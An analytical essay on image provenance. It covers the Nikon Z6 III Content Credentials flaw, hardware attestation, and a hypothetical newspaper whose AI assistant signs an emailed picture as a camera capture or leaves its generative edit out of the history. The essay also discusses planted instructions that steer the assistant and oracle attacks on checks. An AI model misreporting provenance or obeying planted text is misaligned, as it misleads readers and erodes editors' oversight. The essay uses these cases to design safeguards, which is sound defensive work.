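Nikon announced in October 2024 that an update for its Z6 III camera would add Content Credentials, which it described as preserving the original, unaltered image data recorded by the camera (Nikon, 2024). The update, firmware 2.00, came out on 27 August 2025, with the function still officially in beta. Nikon aimed the accompanying Nikon Authenticity Service mainly at media organisations and at creators who need a high level of trust. Owners requested a certificate through Nikon Imaging Cloud, the company's online service, and loaded it onto the camera.

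Adam Horshack, a photographer who also writes software, owned two Z6 IIIs and had enabled credentials on only one. A week after the release, he tried that camera's multiple-exposure mode, which blends several shots into one and can use a picture already stored on the memory card. The camera didn't check where the stored picture came from. Horshack supplied a picture from his other camera showing the words "Hacked by Horshack!", and the enabled camera signed an image in which everything visible came from the other camera. The Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool accepted it. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, he had not bypassed the cryptographic mechanism.

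On 12 September Horshack posted a second picture, of a pug in a pilot's uniform at the controls of an airliner. Google's Gemini had generated it, and he had disguised it as one of the camera's own raw files, which the camera also signed. In his report, which appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, he stressed that the picture was a digital copy of the source image, not a photograph of a screen. It had a purple tint because he hadn't yet written a proper colour conversion.

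No AI agent took part. A person chose the pictures and pressed the shutter. The case matters here because the camera signed a false capture claim even though the signing process worked as built. The key was genuine and was in the camera that the certificate described, and the firmware was Nikon's own, unmodified. The camera was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, since it had the authority to sign captures and used it on a file that somebody else supplied.

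Nikon seems to have anticipated the general danger. It stated in its firmware notes that it did not support in-camera editing for adding provenance data. Multiple exposure may have escaped that restriction because it is a way of shooting rather than editing. Thom Hogan, who writes about Nikon cameras, argued in zsystemuser's *Content Inauthentication* that the fix was probably simple: the camera should refuse to authenticate a multiple exposure whose base picture isn't already authenticated. He blamed the flaw on a lack of outside testing.

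### When Nikon suspended and revoked

Horshack's posts in FM Forums' *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available* (2025) date the discovery to 3 September. Nikon later said it confirmed the issue on 4 September, and it suspended the service on 5 September. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, the suspension stopped owners from installing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until they next connected to Nikon Imaging Cloud, which then removed it.

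The date of the revocation is harder to establish. On 19 September Nikon emailed registered users that their certificates "will be invalidated", but also that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid". Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* has the same ambiguity, describing Nikon as about to revoke certificates that are already invalid. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation of Horshack's certificate to November 2025.

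PetaPixel's article, from the week after the email, suggests an earlier revocation date. It reports that Horshack's pictures failed validation when somebody forced the software to check for revocation. That check could hardly have caught them unless the certificate authority already listed his certificate as revoked. The revocation Nikon announced on 19 September had therefore probably taken effect for at least his camera within about a week. The November date might refer to a later step, such as revoking a certificate higher in the chain, but that is a guess.

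Most validators didn't check online for revocation by default, so the pug picture continued to pass. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source C2PA program, to change its default. Some newer software omits the online check on purpose. According to Encypher's documentation, the company's C2PA validator fetches nothing from the network during verification and reads revocation evidence only if the signer attached it to the manifest. This makes its reports reproducible, but a camera that signs a picture before anyone knows of a flaw can't attach evidence of a later revocation.

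Hogan expected a fix "probably soon". Almost a year later, on 25 August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* noted that the Authenticity Service was still disabled. Nikon released firmware 2.01 for the Z6 III on 14 October 2026. What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost as NX Tether gains new camera* describes changes to exposure, autofocus and remote shooting, but none to the Authenticity Service or the multiple-exposure flaw.

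Probably few people were deceived. Heise online's *Photo news* column judged that the damage from actual fake photographs was likely minor, because hardly anyone was using the system yet.

### "Take a picture" and "sign this file"

A camera with a properly enclosed key accepts only requests to take a picture now. The requester can choose when to shoot and where to point the lens but can't supply a file. The flaw in the Z6 III was that one shooting mode also let the requester include a file.

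A signing service on a server receives a request to sign an existing file. DigiCert's library, for example, accepts "digital capture" as the source type for any file the caller submits. No sensor is involved, so protecting the key, however carefully, cannot make the claim of sensor capture true. The label's reliability depends on whether the caller knows how the file was made and is willing to report it.

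Tool makers can still influence what a careless caller asserts. In 2026 the Content Authenticity Initiative (2026) changed c2patool to treat the incoming file as existing work by default. The tool adds the file as a parent ingredient and starts the history with `c2pa.opened`. To start it with `c2pa.created` instead, a caller has to select an option. An assistant that doesn't consider the choice will therefore produce a modest and accurate opening entry, but one that has decided to present the file as new can easily do so.

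The two arrangements differ mainly in what the service accepts, rather than in where the key is held. In the Authenticity Imaging System that Canon began to offer news organisations in May 2026, the camera generates the manifest information, and a service later issues public certificates and applies time-stamps. A server can contribute to a sound capture claim in this way if it accepts only material that a camera has already signed and verifies that signature. The danger comes from a service that accepts a bare file with a caller's description of it.

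An AI agent with access to the Courier's signing service could sign ten thousand generated pictures as "captures" without using a camera, whereas access to a phone's camera would only let it photograph what was in front of the lens.

### What secure hardware and attestation add

A camera can keep its private key in a secure chip that signs with the key and never releases it. According to The Phoblographer, Leica adds a dedicated chipset for credentials to its cameras, while Nikon users load a certificate through the cloud. Horshack doubted that the Nikon Z6 III had the kind of security module that C2PA recommends, though he didn't test this.

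Such a chip supports the key proposition. It would not have prevented the pug image from being signed, because Horshack never needed to copy the key. A chip that receives only a hash to sign cannot determine whether the hash belongs to a photograph.

Device attestation covers part of that gap. The secure chip signs a report on the device with another key, which the manufacturer certified at the factory. The report can record which operating system started, whether anyone has tampered with it, which app made the request, and that the new signing key was generated inside the chip. A certificate authority reads the report before it issues a certificate. A photograph's viewer normally doesn't see the report and has to rely on the authority having checked it.

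Google described such an arrangement for its Pixel 10 phones in September 2025. The phone's Titan M2 security chip generates and stores the signing keys, and Google's certificate authority uses attestation to confirm that the request comes from a genuine phone and from the expected camera app. Each key signs only one picture, so that nobody can use the certificates to link a person's photographs to one another. An AI assistant that runs as an ordinary app on the phone can't pass itself off as the camera app and have a file from its inbox signed as a capture. This is real support for the sensor proposition. (It didn't extend to the photograph's location, which the Pixel 10 Pro stored outside the protected bytes.)

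Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of mistakes. A perfect attestation report from the Z6 III would have confirmed to its certificate authority that the camera was running Nikon's genuine firmware 2.00, the version with the flaw. Once someone finds the mistake, attestation becomes more useful, because an authority can refuse new certificates to devices that still run the faulty version. PetaPixel had hoped that Nikon could similarly disable signing on every camera without the corrected firmware.

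An attacker with the right equipment might be able to replace the sensor's signal before it reaches the processor, and even a good camera app would then sign the substitute without detecting the change. That takes far more skill than choosing a label in a signing tool. A much easier attack doesn't require tampering with the device.

### Photographing a screen

If a photographer fills the frame with a good monitor displaying an AI-generated picture, the sensor records the light from the screen correctly, the camera app processes it as usual, and the chip signs the result. The key and sensor propositions are both true, but the scene in the picture was never in front of the camera. Stronger protection between the sensor and the key can't prevent this, because everything between them worked.

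Horshack's first demonstration included a picture of this sort. He made the words "Hacked by Horshack!" in Photoshop and photographed them with the camera that had no credentials. If he had used the enabled camera instead, he would have obtained a signed picture of the same words without using any flaw. The later attack with the pug gave him a direct digital copy, without the glare, fine patterns and slight distortions that can appear in a photograph of a screen.

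Closing the flaw therefore forces a forger to return to a method that leaves traces, though people may not reliably notice them. The forensic detector DRCT did much worse on images digitised a second time, which suggests that re-recording a picture can also blur the traces of AI generation.

The heise online column disputes that photographing a monitor is enough to undermine the system. It argues that provenance includes who took the picture, where, when and with which device. A picture of the US president has little credibility if an unknown person photographed it from a monitor in a village. It is much more credible if a well-known agency photographer took it in front of the White House, and even more so if a signature protects those details.

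This fairly describes how an editor would judge a picture, but it means relying less on the capture claim than on the photographer's reputation and on details that can also be unreliable. Canon warns that the time its cameras record comes from an internal clock and may not match the actual time of capture. On the day he found the Nikon flaw, Horshack also traced a separate bug in which the Z6 III read its certificate's start time, given in Greenwich Mean Time, as local time. In time zones behind Greenwich, the camera failed to attach credentials to honest photographs for hours. A reputation helps only when the reader knows the name, and many important pictures come from bystanders whom no editor has heard of.

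A camera can also gather evidence about the scene itself. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) combines a camera signature with a check that the subject was three-dimensional rather than a flat image on a screen. The camera records the necessary information as it takes the picture, and the photographer later uploads the file to get a report with a shareable web address. News organisations could use a beta version from July 2025. According to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*, individual photographers got access on 2 December 2026. It covers only still pictures.

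A small calculation with invented numbers shows why such a check could be worth more than a better lock on the key. Suppose a reader gives the key proposition a probability of 0.999, the sensor proposition 0.99 if the key proposition holds, and the scene proposition 0.95 if both of the others hold. The probability that all three hold is

0.999 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.940.

Making the key perfectly secure would raise this probability by about a tenth of a percentage point. Catching most photographed screens would raise the 0.95 to 0.98 and the overall probability to 0.969. For a file from a general signing service, no hardware backs the 0.99, which depends on how often the caller labels files truthfully.

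Sony's description gives no error rates for the 3D check, so how much the check contributes is unknown. The check also tests only whether the subject is three-dimensional, which doesn't establish the scene proposition. Actors on a film set are three-dimensional, and so is a real riot captioned with the wrong city. A genuine subject can also be flat, such as a document or a poster on a wall. Sony states that the service verifies how a photo was created, not whether what the photo is claimed to show is true.

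### A picture arrives by email

Suppose a stranger emails the Courier a photograph of a minister accepting an envelope in a car park. The file has no manifest. The AI assistant has access to a general signing tool. It decides the picture looks like a photograph, chooses `c2pa.created` with the source type `digitalCapture`, and gets the file signed with the newspaper's key, although it could have described the file accurately.

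| | Signed as a capture | Signed as a received file |
|---|---|---|
| First action | `c2pa.created`, source type `digitalCapture` | `c2pa.opened` |
| Ingredient | None | The emailed file, as parent, without a manifest |
| Signature | The Courier's | The Courier's |
| Validator's result | Trusted, no errors | Trusted, with a note that the ingredient's provenance is unknown |

The false manifest gets a cleaner validation result than an accurate one would. The assistant has broken a C2PA rule, which reserves `c2pa.created` for new content, but the validator doesn't have the earlier file or any indication that one exists.

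A reader can learn from the false manifest that the Courier's key signed this picture, that the picture hasn't changed since, and, from the time-stamp, that the signature existed by a certain time. She can't learn when the picture was made or whether any camera was involved. The key proposition is only partly true, because a key signed the file but it wasn't a capture device's key.

A careful reader could notice this, because the certificate is in a newspaper's name, the claim generator is Courier Photo Desk, which isn't a camera, and there is no camera manifest underneath. But the same features would appear if a staff photographer had used an older camera that can't sign, and the picture desk had correctly labelled her work as a capture when it imported the file. Without a camera manifest, the reader has only the newspaper's word for the capture claim, which may still be true.

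If the assistant also copies the file's ordinary metadata into created assertions, the manifest would show readers the Courier's signed statement that a particular camera took the picture in a particular car park, although the newspaper has no better evidence for this than an unsigned email.

The picture may also be a genuine photograph. The label would then be true by luck, and the reader could not tell it from a label the Courier had checked. To find out more, she would have to ask the newspaper who took the picture and whether the photographer still has the original camera file. The Courier's staff could start with the email, if the assistant kept it.

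## How certification and signing rules limit what an agent can assert

When the Courier signs a stranger's picture as a capture, the validator's "trusted" result depends on a certificate from an authority on the C2PA Trust List. The newspaper's publishing software must pass C2PA's Conformance Program to be eligible for that certificate. If the programme controlled who may write a product's assertions, "trusted" would give readers some reason to believe what the manifest says.

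### What a trusted certificate requires

C2PA launched the programme on 4 June 2025. It covers products that create Content Credentials (generators), products that check them (validators), and certificate authorities. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (July 2026), 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and applicants had to queue.

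An applicant to the conformance programme signs a legal agreement with C2PA, submits diagrams and documentation, and answers questions from the programme's staff. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the maker of a generator product must also describe how the product creates and stores keys, which other systems it relies on, and how it guards against misconfiguration and abuse. C2PA lists the products that pass, and Shanley points out that only these are eligible for a claim-signing certificate from an authority on the official list.

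The detailed rules are in two documents. The Certificate Policy covers how authorities issue certificates and how products use them. The Generator Product Security Requirements define two assurance levels for those products, with stricter controls at level 2. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate company SSL.com, says that higher levels often require a hardware security module, a dedicated device that protects keys.

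C2PA sets a maximum level for each product based on its design. According to C2PA (2025), the authority then looks at the design and the state of the particular installation and writes a level into the certificate. That level can be lower than the product's maximum.

According to Shanley, these certificates identify the application or service that produced the signature, not the author of the content. The Courier's certificate is therefore a certificate for Photo Desk, although it carries the newspaper's name.

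Some older pictures can count as trusted without meeting these requirements. Before the programme existed, C2PA's Verify website relied on an Interim Trust List. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026, but content signed with a listed certificate while it was in force remains valid under the older trust model. C2PA encourages software makers to show readers which trust model applies, but doesn't require it.

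### Whether the rules reach the assertions

The Content Authenticity Initiative defines the assurance level as the level of confidence that the claims a product signs reflect "its intended behavior". In the dishonest version of the example, Photo Desk is meant to sign the list of edits that the assistant sends. It still behaves as intended when the assistant leaves out the generative fill, so a level 2 certificate would be no less appropriate than before.

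C2PA says the security requirements cover, among other things, the security of assertions "at generation and in transit". Protection in transit means that nobody can change the list of assertions between the assistant and the signing step. Protection at generation could mean only that no intruder can interfere with the program that writes an assertion. It could also mean that the program must be able to determine whether the assertion is true. Only this stronger reading would exclude an AI agent's freely worded history.

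According to SSL.com's guide, applicants must also describe their controls against unauthorised or fraudulent signing. The assistant's signing is authorised, but a strict reviewer might call the false history it signs fraudulent and ask how Photo Desk would prevent it.

C2PA's programme page, its 2025 explanation, its deployment guidance and the Content Authenticity Initiative's summary don't mention AI agents or state any limit on who may supply assertions to a certified product. The Certificate Policy or the Security Requirements could contain such a limit, but commercial practice suggests that it is loose if it exists. DigiCert says its signing platform handles conformance for its customers, yet its library lets the calling program choose the source type and write the list of edits.

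### The dispute over self-reporting

Golaszewski and colleagues say that C2PA's certification programme relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines a product's functionality or source code. They also say that the programme sets no security requirements for validators. In their full study of version 0.1 of the programme, they write more harshly that C2PA certifies products "without technical review or defined requirements".

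C2PA doesn't appear to have answered this criticism directly. Its earlier explanation, from 2025, says applicants provide evidence of conformance and that the programme "allows for" third-party testing. The later deployment guidance calls a listing "an independent signal" that a product implements the standard correctly.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. C2PA's staff are independent of the applicant and do carry out a review, but descriptions of the process mention only diagrams, documents and questions. Allowing outside tests is also different from requiring them. The programme may have become stricter since version 0.1. Young and colleagues, writing for Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, say that it now defines and enforces security levels. They still want C2PA to encourage friendly testers to keep attacking its specifications and products. Golaszewski and colleagues ask for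 independent security audits.

An audit would help with the Courier's problem only if the auditor had a relevant rule to apply. Someone who tested Photo Desk would quickly find that it signs any well-formed list of edits, but the product would still pass if no rule prohibited this.

In the meantime, the newspaper can restrict its own assistant. To infer that *A* is true from a claim of *A* signed with the Courier's key, a reader must accept that anything signed with that key counts as the Courier's statement and that the Courier is an authority on *A*. Each measure below supports one of these premises.

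### Letting the editing program write the history

Photo Desk could build the list of the assistant's edits from the editing program's log instead of the assistant's own account. A generative fill in that program would then get its AI label regardless of what the assistant would have written.

This makes the Courier a better authority on edits, because its edit history now comes from the software that performed them. It doesn't make the Courier a better authority on capture, because the editing software had no part in taking the picture.

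The program can also detect changes made elsewhere. It hashes the picture whenever it saves it and compares the hash when it next opens the file. If the assistant has meanwhile sent the picture to an online service that changed it, the hashes differ. The program can't determine what the service did, but it can set the completeness flag to false.

This is less convenient for the newspaper, which has to either give up tools that keep no log or publish incomplete histories. A log might also show only that a model filled a region 400 pixels wide, not that a bystander had been standing there. The assistant can still supply that description as a gathered assertion.

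The log may still credit a person with the assistant's edits, and someone with administrator rights can replace the program. Attestation offers some protection against replacement. In a document for version 1.4 of the standard, C2PA described signed evidence that combines the hash of a claim with measurements of the running application. A signing service could use this evidence to confirm that an unmodified editing program had assembled the claim. The service would still have to trust the program's makers, because unmodified software can sign a fabricated image, as Nikon's firmware did with a picture of a pug flying an airliner.

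### Refusing labels that the service can't confirm

The Courier needs more than an instruction telling its assistant to label everything honestly. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) reject natural-language instructions as the only safeguard, because such instructions are ambiguous and a planted instruction can override them. They recommend structured permissions that ordinary software can enforce, even when someone has tricked the AI system.

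Structured permissions work best on things that people can list, such as files and databases. They work less well on open-ended tasks. "Write an honest history" is an open-ended task, but source types form a short list, so the signing service can control access to each of them as it would to a folder. The Courier's rules might look like this:

| What the assistant asks for | What the service requires |
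|---|---|
| `digitalCapture` for a file from outside | No evidence suffices; the service uses `c2pa.opened` and keeps any camera manifest |
| `humanEdits` | A log entry from a staff member's own account |
| A generative AI label | A record from the generator, or a person's confirmation |
| "All actions included: yes" | An unbroken log from opening to export |

A photograph from a C2PA camera loses no provenance information under the first rule, because the camera's manifest already contains the capture claim. The stranger's emailed picture gets an accurate history that starts with a file of unknown origin.

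These rules also support the premise that the Courier is an authority on what it says, mostly by limiting what it can assert. A staff photographer with an older camera can't get her genuine picture labelled as a capture, even if she is standing next to the picture editor. Careful retouching by hand goes unlabelled if the editing program kept no log.

The rule should also apply to AI labels, even though few people want to make a photograph look less credible. Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, which include making authentic pictures appear synthetic. An attacker could, for example, plant an instruction in a caption telling the assistant to put an AI label on an embarrassing photograph of a minister.

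Without the completeness rule, the scheme would miss the Courier's original problem, because a list with only a crop and a colour adjustment contains no request for a forbidden label.

### Giving the agent a name of its own

South and colleagues want an online service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person has permitted the action. Their design extends the login systems that websites already use with three tokens, or signed digital records. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to the other two, usually says when the permission expires, and can restrict what the permission covers. It can also include an address where services record what the agent did.

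At the Courier, the picture editor could sign a delegation token that lets the assistant sign crops and colour adjustments until Friday. If the assistant then signed its manifests with a separate certificate, under a name such as "Courier AI Assistant", readers could again tell the assistant's claims from the newspaper's.

The separate name supports the premise about whom the key represents. It isn't evidence that the assistant is right about anything, but it lets her use the assistant's error rate, if she knows it, instead of the whole newspaper's average.

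C2PA's certificate rules make it awkward to identify the assistant separately, because they certify products, and an assistant that merely calls Photo Desk isn't a generator product. The Courier might run a separate installation of Photo Desk for the assistant, with its own key, but the Certificate Policy and the issuing authority would determine whether that installation could have a distinct name. An identity assertion is probably easier, since it can name software as well as people. C2PA also permits the newspaper to put the delegation token in a custom assertion, but an ordinary validator couldn't evaluate it.

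The assistant's name is useful only if the assistant can't sign under another one. If it also has access to the staff installation, an attacker can plant an instruction to sign there instead. If the assistant handles every picture at the Courier, its name will be on all of them, and readers will learn to ignore it.

A delegation token that lasts until Friday also leaves the confused deputy problem unsolved, since the assistant can use the token for a picture that its editor never had in mind. Payment systems have limited agents more tightly. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user's signed mandate contains a hash of the transaction, so an agent can't use it to buy something else. Lan and colleagues have proposed an addition that makes each mandate usable only once.

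*Provable Authority* proposes a protocol that checks an agent against the organisation's current record of who may do what, which also covers human staff. The protocol checks that the evidence is fresh, reserves part of any spending limit, and only then issues a single-use credential. Reserving the amount first prevents two simultaneous requests from both using the last of the budget.

The same approach would give the Courier something close to Hardy's remedy for the compiler. An editor would approve the hash of one picture and the hash of one list of edits, and the service would sign that combination once. A daily limit would stop the assistant from signing ten thousand pictures overnight. But while a payment system can check a purchase against a budget, the editor's approval gives the signing service no way to check whether the list of edits is accurate, so the service could sign a false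 list that the editor had approved.

### Requiring a person's signature for capture claims

The Courier could allow capture claims for pictures without a camera manifest if a named person also signs them. The older camera's photographs would then get their label back. The person's signature would go in an identity assertion that covers the capture claim and the hard binding, and the service would refuse the label without it.

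An editor's signature gives the reader another authority to consider. She can telephone the photographer, ask for neighbouring frames or find out who was in the car park, which the signing service can't do. But her key has to be out of the assistant's reach. Storing its PIN in the program's settings, which DigiCert's library allows, could let the assistant sign as her.

The rule for capture claims takes up her time, often just before a deadline. C2PA's deployment guidance, by contrast, advises buyers to ask whether a tool applies credentials automatically, without relying on individuals to switch them on. That is sensible advice for AI labels, which people might forget or prefer to avoid, but the rule for capture claims is meant to interrupt her.

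Users who see too many requests can also start granting them without a proper review, which South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". To illustrate the effect here with invented numbers, suppose the assistant proposes capture claims for 1,000 pictures, of which 950 are genuine, and the editor never rejects a genuine one.

| How the editor works | False claims she signs | Probability that a signed claim is true |
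|---|---:|---:|
| Examines every picture and catches 80% of the false ones | 10 | 0.990 |
| Examines a quarter with the same care and approves the rest | 40 | 0.960 |
| Approves everything | 50 | 0.950 |

In the last row her signature adds nothing to the assistant's claim, except that her name is now on it.

South and colleagues suggest leaving routine cases to fixed rules and asking people only about rare or sensitive ones. The Courier's rules would partly do this, because a picture with a camera manifest never reaches the editor. The newspaper could also require her to record what she checked, though she could start filling that in out of habit too.

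She also has to see the statement she is signing. If the assistant writes the summary on her screen, it can describe the picture as "staff photo, checked" even if that doesn't match the claim. The signing software should therefore generate the summary from the actual assertions. Even then, she can overlook something important. South and colleagues give an example in which an AI agent recommends a diagnosis without having been able to watch a video in the patient's file. The agent adds its usual note that it hasn't used all the information, and the doctor misses the note.

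An identity assertion doesn't by itself mean that the signer checked anything. If the Courier wants the assertion to mean "I have checked where this came from", it has to tell its editors and readers so.

### Comparing the manifest with independent records

Before Photo Desk signs a history, it could look for evidence that contradicts it. For example, if the newspaper's network log showed that the assistant sent the photograph to a generative service at 14:20, but the history didn't mention AI, Photo Desk would refuse to sign. The joint watermark check from the experiment by Nemecek and colleagues could also provide such evidence when a tool watermarks its output.

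Photo Desk also has the camera original, so it could apply the recorded crop and colour adjustment to that file and compare the result with the finished picture. If the two still differed greatly where the bystander stood, the difference would need an explanation. Young and colleagues similarly recommend that verification sites show readers where a picture was edited and, if possible, thumbnails of the earlier files. The signer can make a better comparison than readers can because it has the full original.

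Photo Desk has no original to compare with the emailed picture. But if an AI service made the picture and stored its manifest on a server, a watermark might lead Photo Desk to that manifest even if someone had stripped the manifest from the file. Young and colleagues say that combining a securely signed manifest with a watermark can give high-confidence results. Content fingerprints can also lead to a stored manifest, but their matches are approximate, and C2PA recommends that a person review them.

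All these checks reduce how often the Courier's process signs a false history. They need storage for logs and originals, a detector for each watermark, and someone to handle false alarms. For example, strong noise reduction could look like an unrecorded edit.

The records also have to be independent of the assistant. If the assistant wrote both the history and the log, a match between them is no evidence that the history is true. A network log won't show what a freelancer did last week, and many generators leave no watermark.

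An attacker could use the check to improve a forgery. Young and colleagues warn of "oracle attacks", in which somebody queries a watermark detector repeatedly. Similarly, an assistant that gets a precise error message after every refusal can keep adjusting the picture until Photo Desk accepts it. After one or two refusals, the file should go to a person, and the assistant shouldn't be able to submit it again.

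### How the measures work together

The measures differ most clearly in which false statements they would stop. The table assumes that each measure works as designed and that the assistant has no other access to the key.

| Measure | The assistant omits its generative fill | The assistant labels the emailed picture a capture | A picture editor deliberately approves a false capture claim |
|---|---|---|---|
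| Edits come from the program's log | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Service refuses unconfirmed labels | Stops the false claim of completeness | Stops it | Stops it, if editors can't override the rule |
| Agent has its own name | Shows who wrote the history | Shows who made the claim | No effect, if she signs as herself |
| A person signs capture claims | No effect | Stops it, if she checks | Puts her name on it |
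| Comparison with other records | Stops it, if the fill left a trace | May find a contradiction | May find a contradiction |

The log and the refusal rules are probably the best place for the Courier to start, because they don't depend on anyone paying attention at 11 p.m. The refusal rules would also block many truthful labels, though a person's signature could restore some of them. The comparison is most useful against mistakes that the log can't record.

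Readers can see a separate name or an editor's signature in the manifest, but not whether Photo Desk built the list of edits from a log, refused unconfirmed labels or compared the history with other records. The Courier could describe its rules in another signed assertion, but readers would have to trust that description too.

The certificate could solve part of this problem, because an outside authority writes the assurance level into it and the assistant can't change that level. C2PA could require products at a certain level to record only edits they have observed. A validator could then show readers that the signer's software had met that requirement. This would mean little unless someone other than the maker tested the software, for instance by trying to get it to sign a history with an edit missing.

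## What people conclude from a valid credential

A validator returns status codes, but most readers see only how an app displays them, often as a small badge beside the picture. C2PA's guidance for app designers recommends a display that lets people understand a file's provenance and decide how much to trust it. Whether a badge can do that depends on how people interpret it.

### Three meanings of "authentic"

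C2PA's explainer describes its badge as a sign that a file is "authentic and intact", but also says that C2PA does not vouch for the truth of the content. The two statements are consistent because C2PA uses "authentic" to mean only that the file has not been tampered with.

People usually mean more by "authentic" than that a credential is valid. Young and colleagues define authentic media as media that a capture device recorded and that represents real scenes, people, places and objects. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) measured perceived authenticity by asking people whether the events in a picture had happened.

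Suppose the Courier's photograph shows a minister on some steps, and the AI assistant has removed the bystander and signed the false edit history. The picture is authentic under C2PA's definition. Under Young and colleagues' definition it is a mixture, because a camera recorded most of it and a model generated the rest. In the everyday sense it is partly authentic at best, because the minister did stand there but was not alone. A reader who sees "authentic" on a badge has no reason to assume C2PA's meaning.

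C2PA's deployment guidance makes a stronger claim than the explainer. It says Content Credentials let the public quickly answer questions such as who created a file and whether AI was used. But the core standard doesn't cover who created the content, and a credential includes information about AI use only if the signer provided it.

The guidance is to check whether the verification tool flagged the file as AI-generated or modified. The tool finds nothing to flag in the Courier's dishonest manifest, so a reader who wants to know whether AI was used will probably conclude that it wasn't.

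Neither "valid" nor "trusted", as the guidance defines them, means that the content is true. The guidance advises publishers to explain the badge in plain language because most of the public won't know the standard. But a badge in a news feed leaves little room for an explanation.

### How people read honest credentials

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested C2PA-style displays on 595 people in the US and UK. Participants saw a mock Twitter feed with nine images and videos and rated, on five-point scales, how much they trusted each one and how far they agreed with a claim about it. They then rated the same posts again, this time with an icon that opened a panel of provenance information.

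About half the participants saw only normal credentials. The others saw a mixed feed, in which some credentials were "incomplete" (an edit was missing from the record) or "invalid" (somebody had tampered with it). The researchers didn't explain these terms beforehand. The table gives the average change between the two rounds.

| Credential | Trust, true claim | Belief, true claim | Trust, false claim | Belief, false claim |
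|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal, in a feed with no others | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.24 | −0.35 |
| Normal, in a mixed feed | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 | −0.57 |

All the changes except the first two are statistically significant. The most striking is that belief in true claims fell by 1.24 points when the credential was invalid. Participants apparently took a fault in the record to be a fault in the picture. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of provenance with the credibility of the media itself.

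The rows aren't fully comparable, because different posts had different credentials, and only two posts were ever "incomplete". Nobody rated the feed twice without credentials, so rating it a second time may account for some of the change. Comparing participants with each other avoids both problems. People who saw one news article with an incomplete credential lowered their trust by 0.48 points more than people who saw the same article with a normal one.

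Weaker evidence suggests that people also make the opposite mistake of treating signed content as true. The feed included a genuine photograph of a meteor that seemed to be falling into a volcano but probably came down about ten kilometres away. For lifestyle posts that were not composites, credentials raised belief by 0.21 points but brought participants no closer to the truth on average. That would happen if credentials raised belief in true and false claims about equally.

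Credentials did help people recognise composites, which are pictures made from two or more others. Belief in the claims about these pictures fell by 0.92 points for lifestyle posts and 0.82 for national ones. But the researchers based the provenance panels on what the fact-checking site Snopes found about each picture. Participants became more sceptical because the panels showed them the picture's true history, which the Courier's assistant would withhold.

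### What newer studies add

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which surveyed 6,114 adults in Norway, the UK and the US in late 2024. Each participant saw previews of six news articles, three from a source with high public trust and three from one with low trust (in the UK, BBC News and The Sun). Below the picture was either nothing, a Content Credentials logo, a short summary of the picture's source, or a full panel with details of edits.

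The labels significantly improved ratings of the pictures' credibility and transparency, and increased trust in the news source. The credibility ratings covered fairness, accuracy and bias. People who rate a picture as more accurate because it has a provenance label are, to some extent, treating the signature as evidence that the picture is true.

Participants couldn't check the labels. The researchers supplied details about a picture when these weren't public, and they used the same placeholder text about edits throughout. All the pictures were stock or editorial photographs, so the experiment didn't lead anyone to believe a fake picture was real. But a newspaper could presumably gain the same credibility from an edit history that its AI assistant had made up.

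Pawelczyk and colleagues studied labels that identify AI content. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures and six with real news photographs. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw three of the six AI pictures labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations. They also raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled pictures by roughly 0.05 standard deviations. The participants were young, with an average age of 31, so other groups may react differently.

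This side effect can be a reasonable inference. With three AI pictures labelled, six of the nine unlabelled pictures were real. Somebody who knew only those numbers should have raised her estimate of the chance that an unlabelled picture was real from 50% to 67%. The inference becomes unreliable when a deceiver can choose which pictures go without a label.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people about accurate and misleading social media posts and tested the effect of wrong AI labels. The study did not pair human-made images only with true claims and AI images only with false ones, which would have let participants appear accurate while judging every claim by its label.

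That design matters because AI labels don't indicate whether content is factual, as the Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security's *AI Labels in Practice* explains. In a press release from the German science news service idw, Höltervennhoff says that "transparency alone is not sufficient" and that the effect depends on how users understand the information.

None of these experiments showed people a false edit history under a valid credential. Their results make it likely that such a history would persuade some readers, but we can't use them to estimate how many.

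### Files without credentials

C2PA gives mixed advice about files that have no credentials. Its explainer's answer to whether people should distrust them is "Maybe", but it also says nobody should make assumptions about a file based only on whether it uses Content Credentials. Its deployment guidance says people should treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously".

An invalid credential means that a check has failed, while a missing one may mean only that the camera couldn't sign or that a social media site removed the record. Most files still have no credentials, so a missing credential is weak evidence about any particular file.

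Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of files without credentials as credentials become common. They worry about genuine material that lacks them, such as a bystander's footage of human rights abuses. They also call for research into how people respond to a mixture of files with and without credentials.

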